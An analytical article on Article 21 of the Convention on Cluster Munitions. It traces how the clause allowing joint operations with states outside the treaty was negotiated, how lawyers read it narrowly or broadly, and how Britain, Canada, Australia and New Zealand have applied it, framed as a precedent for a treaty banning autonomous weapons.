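# Article 21 of the Cluster Munitions Convention and Military Alliances under an Autonomous Weapons Ban

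## What Article 21 says and how it was negotiated

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 107 governments adopted in Dublin on 30 May 2008, bans cluster munitions and bans helping anyone else to use them. Article 21 nevertheless lets countries that have joined (states parties) fight alongside countries that have not (states not party). The most important state not party is the United States, historically the largest user of cluster munitions. Governments and lawyers have disagreed since the convention was adopted about how to reconcile the ban with this permission. Any treaty on autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, would face the same problem, because some of the countries that build them may well stay outside the treaty while their allies join it.

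A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller explosive charges, called submunitions, over a wide area. It endangers civilians both during the attack and afterwards, because some submunitions fail to explode and remain in fields and villages, where they can go off if disturbed. Borrie (2009) gives the example of the American M-30 rocket in *Unacceptable Harm*, the fullest history of the negotiations. Each rocket carries 404 submunitions, and the Pentagon accepted a failure rate of 4 percent at some ranges, so a volley of twelve could leave more than 190 live duds on the ground. Borrie worked for the UN's disarmament research institute, followed the talks from inside and drew on more than 90 interviews. Norway, which launched the talks, paid for the work.

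### The text

In Article 1 of the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), each state party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain or transfer cluster munitions. Article 1(1)(c), the ban on assistance, also prohibits it from acting to "assist, encourage or induce anyone" to do any of these things.

The ban on assistance is the difficult part of the treaty for a country with allies outside it. Armies that fight together share headquarters, fuel, transport, intelligence and air support, and their ability to do this is called interoperability. If a Canadian officer helps plan an offensive in which American artillery then fires cluster shells, whether the officer has "assisted" depends on how broadly the word is interpreted. Where national law makes assistance a crime, the officer may be prosecuted.

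Article 21 has four paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires each state party to encourage states outside the Convention to join. Paragraph 2 requires it to notify the governments it operates with of its own obligations, to promote the Convention's norms, and to make "its best efforts to discourage" states outside the Convention from using cluster munitions. A state party that makes those efforts meets this last duty even if they fail.

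Paragraph 3 allows states parties, their soldiers and their nationals to "engage in military cooperation and operations" with states not party that might do things the Convention forbids its members to do. This permission applies "[n]otwithstanding the provisions of Article 1", but the cooperation must accord with international law.

Paragraph 4 then lists four things that paragraph 3 does not authorise. A state party still may not:

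- develop, produce or otherwise acquire cluster munitions;
- itself stockpile or transfer them;
- itself use them;
- "expressly request" their use where the choice of munitions "is within its exclusive control".

The last item is narrow. An officer who asks an ally for air support and leaves the choice of bomb to the pilot has not expressly requested cluster bombs. An officer who names cluster bombs but shares the decision with the ally does not have exclusive control. The list does not mention assistance. On the broad reading, this omission means that paragraph 3 lifts the ban on assistance during joint operations, while on the narrow reading the ban still applies in full.

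### The Oslo Process and the American objection

The negotiations began because talks had stalled in an older forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States had discussed inhumane weapons there since 1980, but the CCW decides by consensus, and major users of cluster munitions had blocked negotiations on new rules. Israel's heavy use of cluster munitions in southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006 made this obstruction hard to defend. That November, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced a separate conference. In Oslo on 23 February 2007, 46 states committed to conclude, by the end of 2008, a treaty prohibiting cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Further conferences followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. A core group of Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru steered what became known as the Oslo Process.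 China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed away.

Washington still had a large influence on the negotiations. In late 2007 American embassies gave officials in at least some NATO countries a paper titled "Potential Effects of Criminalizing NATO Interoperability". Borrie, who saw the paper, describes it as "sensitive but unclassified". The Americans wrote that the Mine Ban Treaty, the 1997 Ottawa treaty banning antipersonnel landmines, was tolerable only because the allies did not regard such mines as central to their operations. They called cluster munitions "more mission critical". They said a treaty with the draft's ban on assistance and its article on national enforcement would be "unacceptable to the United States" and would damage joint planning, training, logistics and field operations. Officials from several countries told Borrie that Washington continued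 these private talks until the final conference.

US officials' public warnings were cruder. Borrie (2008), in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, quotes Richard Kidd of the State Department as saying in April 2008 that cooperation within NATO was "in the crosshairs of the Oslo treaty". A month later, Kidd's colleague Stephen Mull told journalists that the draft would keep American warships out of disaster relief because most US units have cluster munitions in their inventory. The remark puzzled delegates who noticed it, including some from NATO countries.

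By then about fifteen delegations, most of them American allies, had taken up the issue as a group that diplomats called the "Like-minded". Australia told the Vienna conference in December 2007 that interoperability was a national "red line". Norway, though a NATO member, did not see the difficulty. Its lawyers pointed out that the United States and its allies already fought together under different treaty obligations, since the United States belonged to neither the Mine Ban Treaty nor the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that binds most of its partners.

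### What the allies proposed at Wellington

At the Wellington conference of February 2008, the allies set out their demands in a discussion paper written by Australia's military lawyers. Its eleven co-sponsors were eight NATO members (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Denmark, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic) and three countries outside any military alliance (Finland, Sweden and Switzerland). Its list of problems was nearly identical to the American one, with the sharing of targeting intelligence added. That is good evidence of American influence, though the lawyers were also worried for their own reasons that their soldiers might face prosecution at home.

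The remedies differed widely:

- The United Kingdom proposed deleting the ban on assistance.
- Japan would have kept it only for helping others to develop, produce or obtain cluster munitions. A state party could not have helped the Americans make the weapon, but could have helped them use it. Eight states supported the proposal: Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Denmark, the Czech Republic, Turkey and Australia.
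- France wanted a new article under which nothing in the Convention could be read as "in any way preventing military interoperability" with states not party.
- Germany wanted to add that the ban did not preclude "mere participation in the planning or the execution" of joint operations.
- Canada suggested that states could opt out of the ban if they promised to encourage others to join. It did not say for how long.

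The chair, Ambassador Don MacKay of New Zealand, refused to negotiate on any of these texts before the Dublin conference, and the proposals went to the conference in a compendium. Article 21 kept two of the ideas in altered form. It is a separate article, as France had wanted, and it combines the permission with a duty to encourage other states to join, much as Canada had suggested.

### The Mine Ban Treaty as a precedent

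Campaigners thought no such clause was necessary. The Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of non-governmental organisations that took part in the talks as an observer, pointed to the Mine Ban Treaty, which bans assistance in almost the same words and has nothing like Article 21. Corsi and Rogers (2008), two Harvard law students working with Human Rights Watch, made the most detailed version of the argument in *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance*, a memorandum for the Dublin delegates.

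The negotiators began with what "assist" had come to mean under the Mine Ban Treaty. According to Stuart Maslen's legal commentary on that treaty, a state party that helps an ally breaks the ban only if its help is linked to a particular prohibited act by that ally. It may give logistical support to an army that sometimes lays mines, as long as the support is not for an operation involving mines, and it may treat a soldier injured while laying them. Several governments had set their own limits on this basis. Britain's list of things its forces would not do included planning for the use of mines, training others to use them and providing transport for them. Canada told its troops not to request mines "even indirectly".

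Corsi and Rogers then gave examples from practice. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO let its members refuse bombing missions they considered unlawful. In Iraq in 2003, coalition partners could object to a target by using a "red card", even if they were only supporting the strike. According to a former Australian military lawyer, the Americans generally accepted these objections. American planners also wrote guidelines in advance so that their special forces could work with British and Australian units without causing those units to breach the Mine Ban Treaty.

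The allies answered that cluster munitions were different from mines. They argued in the Wellington paper that an officer in a coalition headquarters can leave the room on the rare occasion when mines come up, but cannot keep withdrawing from planning when the banned weapon is a standard part of the ally's arsenal. They also argued that soldiers under fire call for an effect and do not choose the munition that produces it. The argument had some merit, since the Pentagon had told Congress in 2004 that cluster munitions made up over 80 percent of the US Army's fire support capability.

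Corsi and Rogers replied that an ally's likely use of the weapon is a poor reason for a humanitarian treaty to accommodate it. They also expected use to decline, because American forces had not used cluster munitions since 2003 and the Third Infantry Division, in a report on the Iraq invasion, had called one type of submunition a battlefield "loser".

The precedents show that a coalition can survive when a member refuses particular tasks. They are weaker evidence on the allies' main point, because none involved a banned weapon that the leading partner relied on for most of its artillery fire. Unlike the campaigners, who could name real operations, the allies argued from hypothetical scenarios.

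### Dublin: Schraner's consultations

The final conference opened on 19 May 2008. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of First Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) records the states' positions. Britain, Japan, Denmark, Finland, the Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Italy and Lithuania wanted the matter resolved, most of them explicitly in the text of the treaty. Indonesia, Guatemala and Costa Rica were content with Article 1 as it stood but willing to discuss the matter. Peru also liked Article 1 but thought a clear provision would help to win states over. Zambia asked whether such a provision would in effect allow states to use cluster munitions.

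The conference president, Ambassador Dáithí O'Ceallaigh of Ireland, handed the problem to Ambassador Christine Schraner of Switzerland as a "Friend of the President", a delegate who runs informal talks on one issue and reports back. If the talks produced no agreement, Schraner was to submit the text that seemed to balance the interests best. She was a shrewd choice because Switzerland was one of the Like-minded, so they could hardly complain of bias, and because it was neutral and had little at stake in alliance operations.

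Schraner held one open meeting, then moved to a small room with some fifteen to twenty-two delegations. Military lawyers from Australia, Canada, Japan and Britain dominated the discussion because Schraner wanted to hear first what wording would satisfy them. Many delegations outside the room resented this. The group soon agreed to leave Article 1 alone and write a separate article. By the middle of the week it had a draft in four paragraphs, and the final text kept that structure. Norway's lawyers tried to rewrite the draft so that it would plainly "facilitate military cooperation" without modifying anyone's legal obligations, but the Like-minded preferred Schraner's version. Schraner reported on Friday 23 May that there was broad consensus on paragraphs 1 and 2 but none yet on 3 and 4, according to the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Ninth Session of the Committee of the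 Whole* (2008).

American bases were part of the problem. Britain was legally responsible for US bases on its territory, including Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, and the Americans probably kept cluster munitions at many of them. The British delegation therefore wanted paragraph 3 to say that a state party may "host" states not party that engage in activities banned by Article 1. Japan and Italy had a similar problem. France had no American bases, and Germany had no legal jurisdiction over those on its soil. Schraner put the hosting language into the draft that went to all delegations at the end of the first week.

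Delegates debated the draft on Monday 26 May. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Tenth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) gives the arguments state by state, and the sharpest came from Latin America. Argentina observed that the allies had first asked for an exception only to Article 1(1)(c), but the draft now made one to all of Article 1. Mexico agreed and said that interoperability had no place in the Convention. Venezuela foresaw two classes of states parties, those that complied and those that "effectively" continued to resort to cluster munitions. Honduras, Guatemala and Uruguay also objected.

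Several allies were unhappy for the opposite reason. Australia thought the ban on expressly requesting cluster munitions might be "problematic on the ground", and Canada, Denmark and Italy shared its doubts about the closing paragraphs. Britain acknowledged that others feared the draft had widened the exception, and asked for a clear understanding of "assist", because under British criminal law anyone who aids or abets an offence is an accessory to it. Japan and New Zealand defended the text as a delicate balance.

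Zambia, speaking in part for the African group, disliked the whole concept but accepted it as part of a compromise. It also questioned the phrase "effective control" in the draft. The adopted text uses "exclusive control", which covers fewer requests.

The Cluster Munition Coalition said it understood the wish to protect soldiers from prosecution. It objected mainly to hosting. The coalition's representatives argued that other states should not negotiate on behalf of the United States, which was not taking part in the negotiations.

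### The last two days

On Tuesday 27 May Schraner submitted a final text without the hosting language. O'Ceallaigh circulated it, allowed no debate and took over the negotiation in person. Only ministers in London could decide the remaining question, which was whether Britain would join a treaty that did not expressly protect it over American bases. The Irish believed they could get a treaty without Britain, but they feared that other allies with stockpiles would then hesitate. This is the main reason Article 21 was among the last points settled. Another reason is that, until Wellington, the allies had tied interoperability to the definition of a cluster munition and to their request for a transition period, so nobody could settle one without the others.

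That evening O'Ceallaigh's team held more than thirty private meetings and asked each delegation whether it could accept the text on interoperability. Late that night the British dropped their demand for hosting language. *The Guardian* reported the same night that Britain was preparing to scrap its entire stock of cluster bombs, and Prime Minister Gordon Brown confirmed the change of policy on Wednesday. Borrie suspects that the British government had decided in the first week, under pressure from the press and campaigners at home, and was holding out for the best terms.

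On Wednesday morning O'Ceallaigh presented the complete treaty. He had added the words "and operations" after "military cooperation" in paragraph 3 of Schraner's article. The campaigners wanted the exception to apply only to Article 1(1)(c), a point Argentina had raised, and wanted "Notwithstanding" replaced with "Without prejudice to" so that Article 1 would clearly take precedence. They argued that the full conference had never properly discussed the issue, but the record of 26 May shows that it had done so at length, although nobody had debated the final wording. Canada's Earl Turcotte called the existing text a red line, Britain also refused the changes, and O'Ceallaigh said that reopening any part of the package would cause all of it to fail. Moments later he agreed to add one word to a different article to satisfy Lebanon. He announced the addition to the conference as a correction,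 and no one objected.

The delegations accepted the package that evening, but the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Sixteenth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) records some regrets. Austria did not believe Article 21 was the best achievable outcome. Côte d'Ivoire had wanted an end to "any complicity" between states parties and states outside the treaty. The Cluster Munition Coalition called the article "the only stain on the Convention" because it was not clear that the treaty still banned intentional assistance, and asked every government to declare that it did. The International Committee of the Red Cross was more positive and saw the provisions on states not party as a strong commitment to ending all use of the weapon. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, who had led for the campaigners on this issue, later told Borrie that the process had been "manipulated".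 He still expected the clause to make no humanitarian difference, because he thought no state party would knowingly help the Americans use cluster munitions.

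## Does Article 21 permit helping an ally that uses cluster munitions?

Both sides of the legal dispute agree that a state party may fight alongside the United States even if American forces fire cluster munitions during the campaign, but that its own forces may not fire them. They disagree about the acts in between, such as planning the strike, fuelling the aircraft or supplying the coordinates, when the person doing them knows which weapon the ally will use. Article 9 obliges each state party to punish what the Convention prohibits, so individual soldiers could face punishment if these acts are prohibited.

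### The two arguments

Agule, Cohen and colleagues (2009), in *Staying True to the Ban on Cluster Munitions*, make the fullest case for the narrow reading. They wrote for Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. They argue that:

- the ban on assistance has no exceptions, since states parties accept it "never under any circumstances" and it covers help to "anyone" with "any activity" the Convention prohibits;
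- paragraph 3 permits taking part in joint operations and does not mention assistance;
- paragraph 4 gives examples of what remains unlawful, not a complete list;
- permission to help would defeat the Convention's purpose and contradict the duty in paragraph 2 to discourage use.

One definition of assistance covers any act or omission that "proximately contributes" to a prohibited activity. This includes both indirect help and passive help, such as letting an ally use one's territory.

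Some of the governments that had pressed for Article 21 told Human Rights Watch informally that it permits even deliberate assistance. Canadian officials defended the broad reading in public between 2012 and 2014, when parliament questioned them about a bill to carry out the Convention. One of them was Lieutenant-Colonel Chris Penny, a military lawyer who had served on Canada's delegation to the negotiations. The case for the broad reading is that:

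- "notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1" puts paragraph 3 above the whole of Article 1, including the ban on assistance;
- armies cannot operate together without helping one another, so permission for joint operations must include permission to help;
- paragraph 4 lists everything that remains unlawful, and assistance is not on the list;
- the clause allowed American allies to join, which brought a universal ban closer.

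### The wording of paragraph 3

The word "notwithstanding" is the strongest support in the text for the broad reading. In ordinary legal English, a permission that applies notwithstanding a rule applies even where the rule would forbid the act. At a committee hearing transcribed in the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2013), Penny argued that Article 1 must therefore mean "never under any circumstances except those permitted by the convention itself".

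In *Breaking New Ground*, Docherty (2009), who supervised the Harvard paper, explains that supporters of the opposing, narrow reading think the phrase only clarifies that states parties may join such operations at all. Hardly anyone disputed this, and lawyers are reluctant to treat a treaty's words as having no effect. But the allies had feared that soldiers might be prosecuted for accidental assistance, and a clause that removes this fear does have an effect. "Notwithstanding" could protect an officer whose general work for a coalition turns out to have contributed to a cluster strike, without protecting one who helped on purpose.

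Paragraph 3 permits members to "engage in military cooperation and operations". In the Senate of Canada's *Proceedings of the Standing Senate Committee on Foreign Affairs and International Trade* (2014), Commodore Scott Bishop gave as examples drawing up an operational plan, sharing intelligence, logistics, refuelling and air traffic control. He said that states had negotiated Article 21 precisely so that such activities would not be prohibited. A supporter of the narrow reading can accept all of these in general and object only when they serve a cluster strike. The rest of paragraph 3 gives this position some support, because the words "that might engage in activities prohibited to a State Party" describe the countries with which a member may cooperate, not the activities it may join.

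Paragraph 3 also requires cooperation to be "in accordance with international law". In a 2010 question-and-answer paper, Human Rights Watch read this as a reference to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how to interpret treaties, and so to the Cluster Munitions Convention's humanitarian purpose. This argument is weak because the Vienna rules govern the interpretation of Article 21 whether or not it mentions international law. And if the phrase reimposed every ban in Article 1, the word "notwithstanding" in the same sentence would have no effect.

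The phrase more naturally refers to the law of armed conflict. Canadian officials accepted that this law still applied in full, so no Canadian could knowingly assist an indiscriminate attack, whether it used cluster munitions or other weapons. Even on the broad reading, then, Article 21 permits help only with strikes that would be lawful if the Convention did not exist.

### What paragraph 4 leaves out

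Paragraph 4 leaves assistance off its list. It also provides that a state party may not "itself" stockpile, transfer or use cluster munitions, which seems to distinguish the state's own acts from help with an ally's.

The last item, on requests, is better evidence for the broad reading. Asking for a strike is a way of encouraging or inducing it, so if the ban on encouragement still applied in full, every such request would already be unlawful. The drafters would then have had no reason to limit the item to requests made "expressly" and to choices within a state party's "exclusive control". Treating the item as an example does not explain these limits.

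These two conditions also mean that the item prohibits almost nothing. A state party seldom has exclusive control over another country's munitions, and Canadian defence officials told parliament that such occasions would be rare. It would be strange if a rule this narrow were all that remained of the ban on encouraging and inducing others.

Supporters of the narrow reading have a good reply on the rest of the list. Paragraph 4 begins "Nothing in paragraph 3 of this Article shall authorise", and listing things that a permission does not cover does not prove that it covers everything else. In its statement at the adoption of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, Iceland described the list as "some examples" and rejected the inference that other departures were allowed. The list is also incomplete. It omits "retain", which Article 1 prohibits alongside stockpiling, yet a joint operation can hardly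 entitle a state party to keep its old cluster bombs.

Agule and colleagues also point out that if the list were complete, a state party could guard an ally's cluster munitions, drive them to the front and identify the targets, as long as it did not fire the munitions itself. Much of the ban would disappear, but that does not show that the negotiators refused to accept this result.

Paragraph 4 therefore helps the allies most on requests, because it suggests that asking for cluster munitions to be used is lawful where the ally shares the choice of munitions. It offers little guidance on other kinds of help, whose legality depends on how far the permission in paragraph 3 extends.

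### Purpose and drafting history

Under the Vienna Convention, an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. In the preamble to the Cluster Munitions Convention, states parties say they are determined to end "for all time" the harm that cluster munitions cause. Human Rights Watch argues that this harm will never end if states parties can help others cause it.

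Penny gave the best answer to this argument in Canadian parliamentary testimony republished on openparliament.ca. Penny said that the purpose was a universal ban and that Article 21 was a "necessary transition provision" that let countries join while their allies remained outside. Other Canadian officials added that the exception would shrink with every new member and disappear once all of Canada's military partners had joined.

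This explains why the Convention has an Article 21, but it does not establish how much the clause permits. A clause that protected only accidental or remote help might also have been enough to bring the allies in. Canadian officials said that Canada and eleven other states could not have joined without an interoperability clause, but that does not show they needed permission for deliberate assistance. Iceland described the clause as meant for a transition, which it hoped would be short, though the United States is still outside the Convention eighteen years later. Iceland also concluded that members kept all their obligations during the transition.

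The Vienna Convention allows interpreters to turn to the drafting history when the text is ambiguous, as it is here. The history helps both sides:

- For the broad reading, the allies rejected Norway's attempt to make clear that the clause modified nobody's obligations, and they later refused to replace "Notwithstanding" with "Without prejudice to". Penny told the House of Commons of Canada committee that Canada had used the case of an officer in a multinational headquarters during the talks to show why it needed the clause.
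- For the narrow reading, the allies failed to have the ban on assistance deleted. One witness, whose testimony is on openparliament.ca, noted that drafts had carried the title "Proposals on Interoperability" and that the conference changed it to "Relations with States not party to this Convention".

Canada's negotiators disagreed about what they had secured. According to openparliament.ca, the head of the delegation told parliament that the allies had insisted on the clause while making clear that it would "in no way" let their troops "advance the use of cluster munitions". Penny belonged to the same delegation. If its members came away with different understandings, we are unlikely to find in the record one intention shared by more than a hundred governments.

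### The duty to discourage

Paragraph 2 is the strongest textual support for the narrow reading. A state party must make its "best efforts to discourage" the use of cluster munitions, and it is hard to see how it could do so while helping to plan a cluster strike. The contradiction is worse for encouragement, which Article 1 bans in the same phrase as assistance and which paragraph 4's list also omits. If omission from that list meant permission, a state party could encourage its ally to use cluster munitions even though paragraph 2 requires it to discourage their use.

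Agule and colleagues conclude from this duty that a state party should find out whether its ally intends to use cluster munitions, object at every stage of planning, and withhold help if the ally goes ahead.

Canada's lawyers answered that the duties belong to different levels of government. Colonel P.K. Gleeson, in the Senate of Canada's *Proceedings of the Standing Senate Committee on Foreign Affairs and International Trade* (2012), called the duties in Article 21's first two paragraphs "strategic obligations". On this view, paragraph 3 deals with the "tactical situation" that arises when persuasion has failed. Two years later, Penny said that governments should discourage the use of cluster munitions at the outset of an operation, and that this duty did not fall on individual soldiers in the field.

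This removes the outright contradiction, since a government can object before a war, lose the argument and then cooperate. But nothing in paragraph 2 limits the duty to diplomats or to the start of a campaign. The duty binds the state, and soldiers act on the state's behalf. Refusing to help with a particular strike is an effort the state can make. However, the duty is only to discourage the *use* of cluster munitions, so it is a weaker reason for refusing to help an ally store or move them.

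The British government has defended its position on practical grounds. In a House of Lords exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cluster Munitions Convention* (2025), a peer asked whether the Human Rights Watch reading could expose British forces to a legal challenge. The minister was satisfied that it could not, because the arrangements had "functioned effectively" since 2010. That is evidence that the arrangements have suited British forces, but not that the British interpretation is correct.

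### Ireland and the Red Cross

Ireland, which had presided over the Dublin conference, took a position between a ban on all help and a general permission. In a March 2009 note quoted by Agule and colleagues, it considered any *deliberate* assistance with a prohibited act inconsistent with the duty to discourage. But it did not want to prosecute anyone for help that was "unintended or inadvertent" or had "only a remote or indirect relationship" to what the ally did. Human Rights Watch objects to the exemption for indirect help.

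The International Committee of the Red Cross (2012), in *Interoperability and National Legislation*, took a similar approach. The ICRC accepted that states parties might, through their role in joint operations, "be associated with" the use, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions. It insisted that the four paragraphs "should be read together as a whole" and that exceptions in national law "must be construed very narrowly". It then named five acts that it considered inconsistent both with the Convention's object and purpose and with the duty to discourage:

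- transporting cluster munitions;
- specifically requesting others to use them;
- ordering their use, "as opposed to passing an order in a chain of command";
- allowing others to stockpile them on territory under a state party's jurisdiction or control;
- training others to use them.

The ICRC said the list was not complete. It also admitted that it had no in-depth knowledge of decision-making in multinational operations, which may be why the list omits intelligence and refuelling. The list also leaves out planning, although elsewhere in the paper the ICRC criticised national laws that would let troops plan for the use of cluster munitions.

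The ICRC went further than paragraph 4 by objecting to any specific request for the use of cluster munitions, whether or not the state party had exclusive control over the choice of munitions. Canada disagreed with the ICRC about the law on transport and training, but not in practice. Bishop said that the Convention prohibits neither, but that the Canadian military would forbid its members to train others in using cluster munitions or to carry them on its own vehicles, ships and aircraft.

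Ireland's test of deliberate help fits most of the text. It gives "notwithstanding" some effect and leaves the duty to discourage intact. It fits the last item of paragraph 4 less well, because that item seems to tolerate some deliberate requests.

### Five hard cases

The two readings give the same answer if the soldier has no reason to think that cluster munitions are involved, but different answers once the soldier knows that they are.

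| What the state party's soldier does | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Works in a joint headquarters, but not on cluster strikes | Lawful | Lawful |
| Helps the headquarters plan a cluster strike | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Refuels an aircraft, knowing it is on its way to a cluster strike | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Passes on coordinates, knowing they are for a cluster strike | Unlawful | Lawful |
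| Calls for air support without knowing what the aircraft carries | Lawful | Lawful |
| Accepts air support after the pilot reports having only cluster munitions | Unlawful | Lawful |
| As commander, approves an ally's decision to use cluster munitions | Unlawful | Lawful |
| As commander, orders an ally to use cluster munitions | Unlawful | Doubtful |

Bishop told senators that an officer in a joint headquarters who had to keep withdrawing from parts of the coalition's work would lose influence, and that the United States "will not want us at the table". Walter Dorn, a professor, disagreed in his testimony on the bill (openparliament.ca). He said that officers can recuse themselves from a particular strike, and that commanders already keep spreadsheets of what each country's forces may not do.

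The military's own evidence supports Dorn. In 2012 a senator asked whether any ally had reprimanded Canada, or refused to operate with it, for declining to take part in operations that might involve cluster munitions. Major-General Jonathan Vance replied that this had "never occurred", and that a coalition would employ such a country's forces in a way that did not break that country's laws. However, a headquarters can work around a junior planner more easily than around its commander.

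A tanker's crew may not know what the aircraft they refuel is carrying, in which case Ireland's exemption for inadvertent help would protect them. If they do know, supporters of the narrow reading may disagree about whether the refuelling is allowed. Human Rights Watch counts refuelling a vehicle that carries cluster munitions as assistance. Under Ireland's test, a government would have to decide whether the fuel was deliberate help with the strike or only remotely connected to it. The government has a better defence if the tanker refuels every aircraft on a patrol than if it is assigned to a single bombing mission.

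Sending an ally **target coordinates** is more closely linked to the strike, because the ally cannot hit the target without them. Human Rights Watch lists identifying targets for cluster attacks as a form of assistance, and under Ireland's test that assistance would be deliberate if the sender knew the ally would use cluster munitions. Coordinates that an analyst entered in a shared database months earlier are different, because the analyst could not know who would use them or how. On the broad reading of Article 21, both are ordinary intelligence sharing unless the attack would be indiscriminate.

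Air support is the most uncomfortable case for the narrow reading. Vance described a Canadian patrol under fire whose forward controller, the soldier who directs aircraft onto targets, calls for help without asking for cluster munitions. The pilot of the only aircraft overhead reports carrying only cluster munitions. The controller must accept the strike or go without, and witnesses in 2013 said that accepting would inevitably look like assisting, encouraging or inducing the use of cluster munitions. On the broad reading, accepting is lawful because the ally chose what to load and the controller did not have exclusive control over that choice.

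Under the narrow reading, the controller has to refuse, even if soldiers may die as a result. Human Rights Watch hopes to prevent this dilemma by having states parties remind allies of their own obligations before and during operations, so that allies plan around them. That should work for a planned attack but is less reliable in an emergency, when the patrol has to take whatever aircraft is nearest.

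**The commander of mixed forces.** In an air campaign, each country usually decides how its own aircraft will strike the targets it takes on. The coalition's commander then signs an air tasking order, which sets out all the countries' missions. Penny accepted that a Canadian commander's signature might technically authorise a cluster strike, but argued that the decision still belonged to the ally. The ICRC's exception for "passing an order" might cover a staff officer who relays the document, but it is unclear whether it covers the commander who signs it.

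An order that starts with the commander is harder to defend. Bishop told senators that the Convention "definitely" prohibits a Canadian officer from specifically asking for cluster munitions, which is a stricter rule than paragraph 4 sets. Penny conceded that some acts of command could "conceivably" count as "indirect use". If a commander's order counts as use by the commander's own country, it is unlawful even on the broad reading, because paragraph 4 forbids a state party to use cluster munitions itself.

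## How states have applied the clause

Few states parties have written their interpretation of Article 21 into law. By 2026, only 33 of the 112 had passed legislation specifically to carry out the Convention, and another 42 considered their existing laws sufficient, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the Cluster Munition Coalition's annual survey. Four close military partners of the United States have legislated on joint operations, but their laws differ.

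### Four national laws

New Zealand's Cluster Munitions Prohibition Act 2009 follows the narrow reading, under which the ban on assistance still applies in full. Members of the armed forces commit no offence "merely by engaging" in operations or exercises with a country outside the Convention that is able to use cluster munitions. Serving alongside US forces is therefore lawful. The exemption does not cover a soldier who knowingly helps to plan a cluster strike, because that goes beyond taking part in the operation.

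Britain took the broad reading. Its Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act 2010 makes assistance a crime, but section 9 provides a defence, covering more than accidental help, if the conduct was part of an international military operation or of military cooperation. In a Lords exchange of June 2025 reproduced by Westminster Brief, the minister said this framework let British forces work regularly with countries outside the Convention, "including in combat". One peer thought the 45 words of paragraph 3 sufficiently answered anyone who doubted the British position, and the minister agreed, though supporters of the narrow reading rely on the same paragraph.

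Australia's 2012 Act amending its Criminal Code exempts conduct in military cooperation with a state not party, subject to exceptions modelled on paragraph 4 of Article 21. The Act thus treats that paragraph as a complete list of what remains forbidden. A separate exemption allows visiting forces from a state not party to keep and move cluster munitions while in Australia. The Australian government said it would not approve any foreign stockpile, but a later government could drop this policy without changing the law.

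Section 11 of Canada's Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act (2014) is the most explicit of the four. In combined operations with a state that is not party to the convention, Canadian personnel may direct or authorise an activity that may involve the ally's use of cluster munitions. They may also expressly request that use, provided the Canadian forces do not have exclusive control over the choice of munitions.

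The Canadian parliament argued most fiercely about exchange soldiers, who serve in an ally's unit under its officers. The government's bill would have let them use cluster munitions. Paragraph 4 forbids a state party to use the weapon "itself", so the bill complied with the Convention only if a Canadian in an American unit acts for the United States rather than Canada. In December 2013 a Commons committee deleted the word "using" from the bill, but exchange soldiers may still acquire, possess and move the weapons.

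In committee testimony on openparliament.ca, Lieutenant-Colonel Chris Penny defended the Canadian approach partly by arguing that there were "scores of different types" of cluster munition, and that a future weapon might be accurate enough to use lawfully yet still fail the Convention's technical tests. The XM1208 shell, which the US Army has since chosen, may be such a weapon. It releases nine advanced submunitions, while the older shells it would replace release 72 or 88, and the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) warns that the XM1208 may still fall under the ban. But the clause applies equally to the older shells, which have failure rates of 6 to 14 percent.

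### How many states are on each side

The Cluster Munition Coalition told the Convention's members in 2024 that a majority of states parties and signatories appeared to agree with it on three disputed matters: assistance in joint operations, foreign weapons on a member's territory, and investment in producers. It described the dissenters as "a small number of states".

The coalition's figures do not show that most of the convention's members consider transit, foreign stockpiling or investment prohibited. The coalition had counted 35 states that considered both transit and foreign stockpiling prohibited, but it removed one in 2024, leaving 34 of the 124 states parties and signatories. At least 38 considered investment prohibited. Most members have given no opinion, so any majority is only among those that have. The dissenters are especially important because they include Britain, Canada and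 Australia, which are among the members most likely to fight alongside American forces.

The coalition's position is also stricter than many of its supporters may realise, because it counts agreeing to rules of engagement that let an ally use cluster munitions as prohibited assistance. When allies go to war together, their governments settle such rules jointly before the fighting starts. A state party would have to block the rule or opt out of it, even if no commander ever ordered a cluster strike.

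### Transit and foreign stockpiling

The Convention does not mention transit, where an ally moves cluster munitions through a state party's territory, or foreign stockpiling, where an ally stores them there. Article 2 defines a transfer as involving a change of ownership and control as well as movement across a border, so the United States would transfer nothing if it trucked its own cluster munitions through Germany. Whether Germany may allow this depends on the ban on assistance and on how much of that ban Article 21 lifts.

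Britain had American bases on its territory, including Diego Garcia, and had failed to get the word "host" into Article 21, so it asked Washington to remove its cluster munitions by 2013. In 2010 the government announced that no foreign stockpiles remained on any UK territory. But according to an American diplomatic cable from May 2009, which *The Guardian* published in December 2010, the two governments had discussed letting American forces bring the weapons back temporarily for particular missions, and a British official wanted to leave any final agreement until Parliament had dealt with the treaty. The Foreign Office denied misleading Parliament.

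The coalition had long listed **Germany** among the opponents of transit and foreign stockpiling, because German law forbids anyone to move cluster munitions into, out of or through the country. In July 2024 a German television investigation reported that the United States had been storing cluster shells at its depot in Miesau, Rhineland-Palatinate. A US Army spokesperson confirmed that shells from there had gone to Ukraine through Germany and Poland. Germany's defence minister and other officials told the broadcaster that they could not confirm the storage or the transit. The coalition then took Germany off its list and asked the government to clarify its position.

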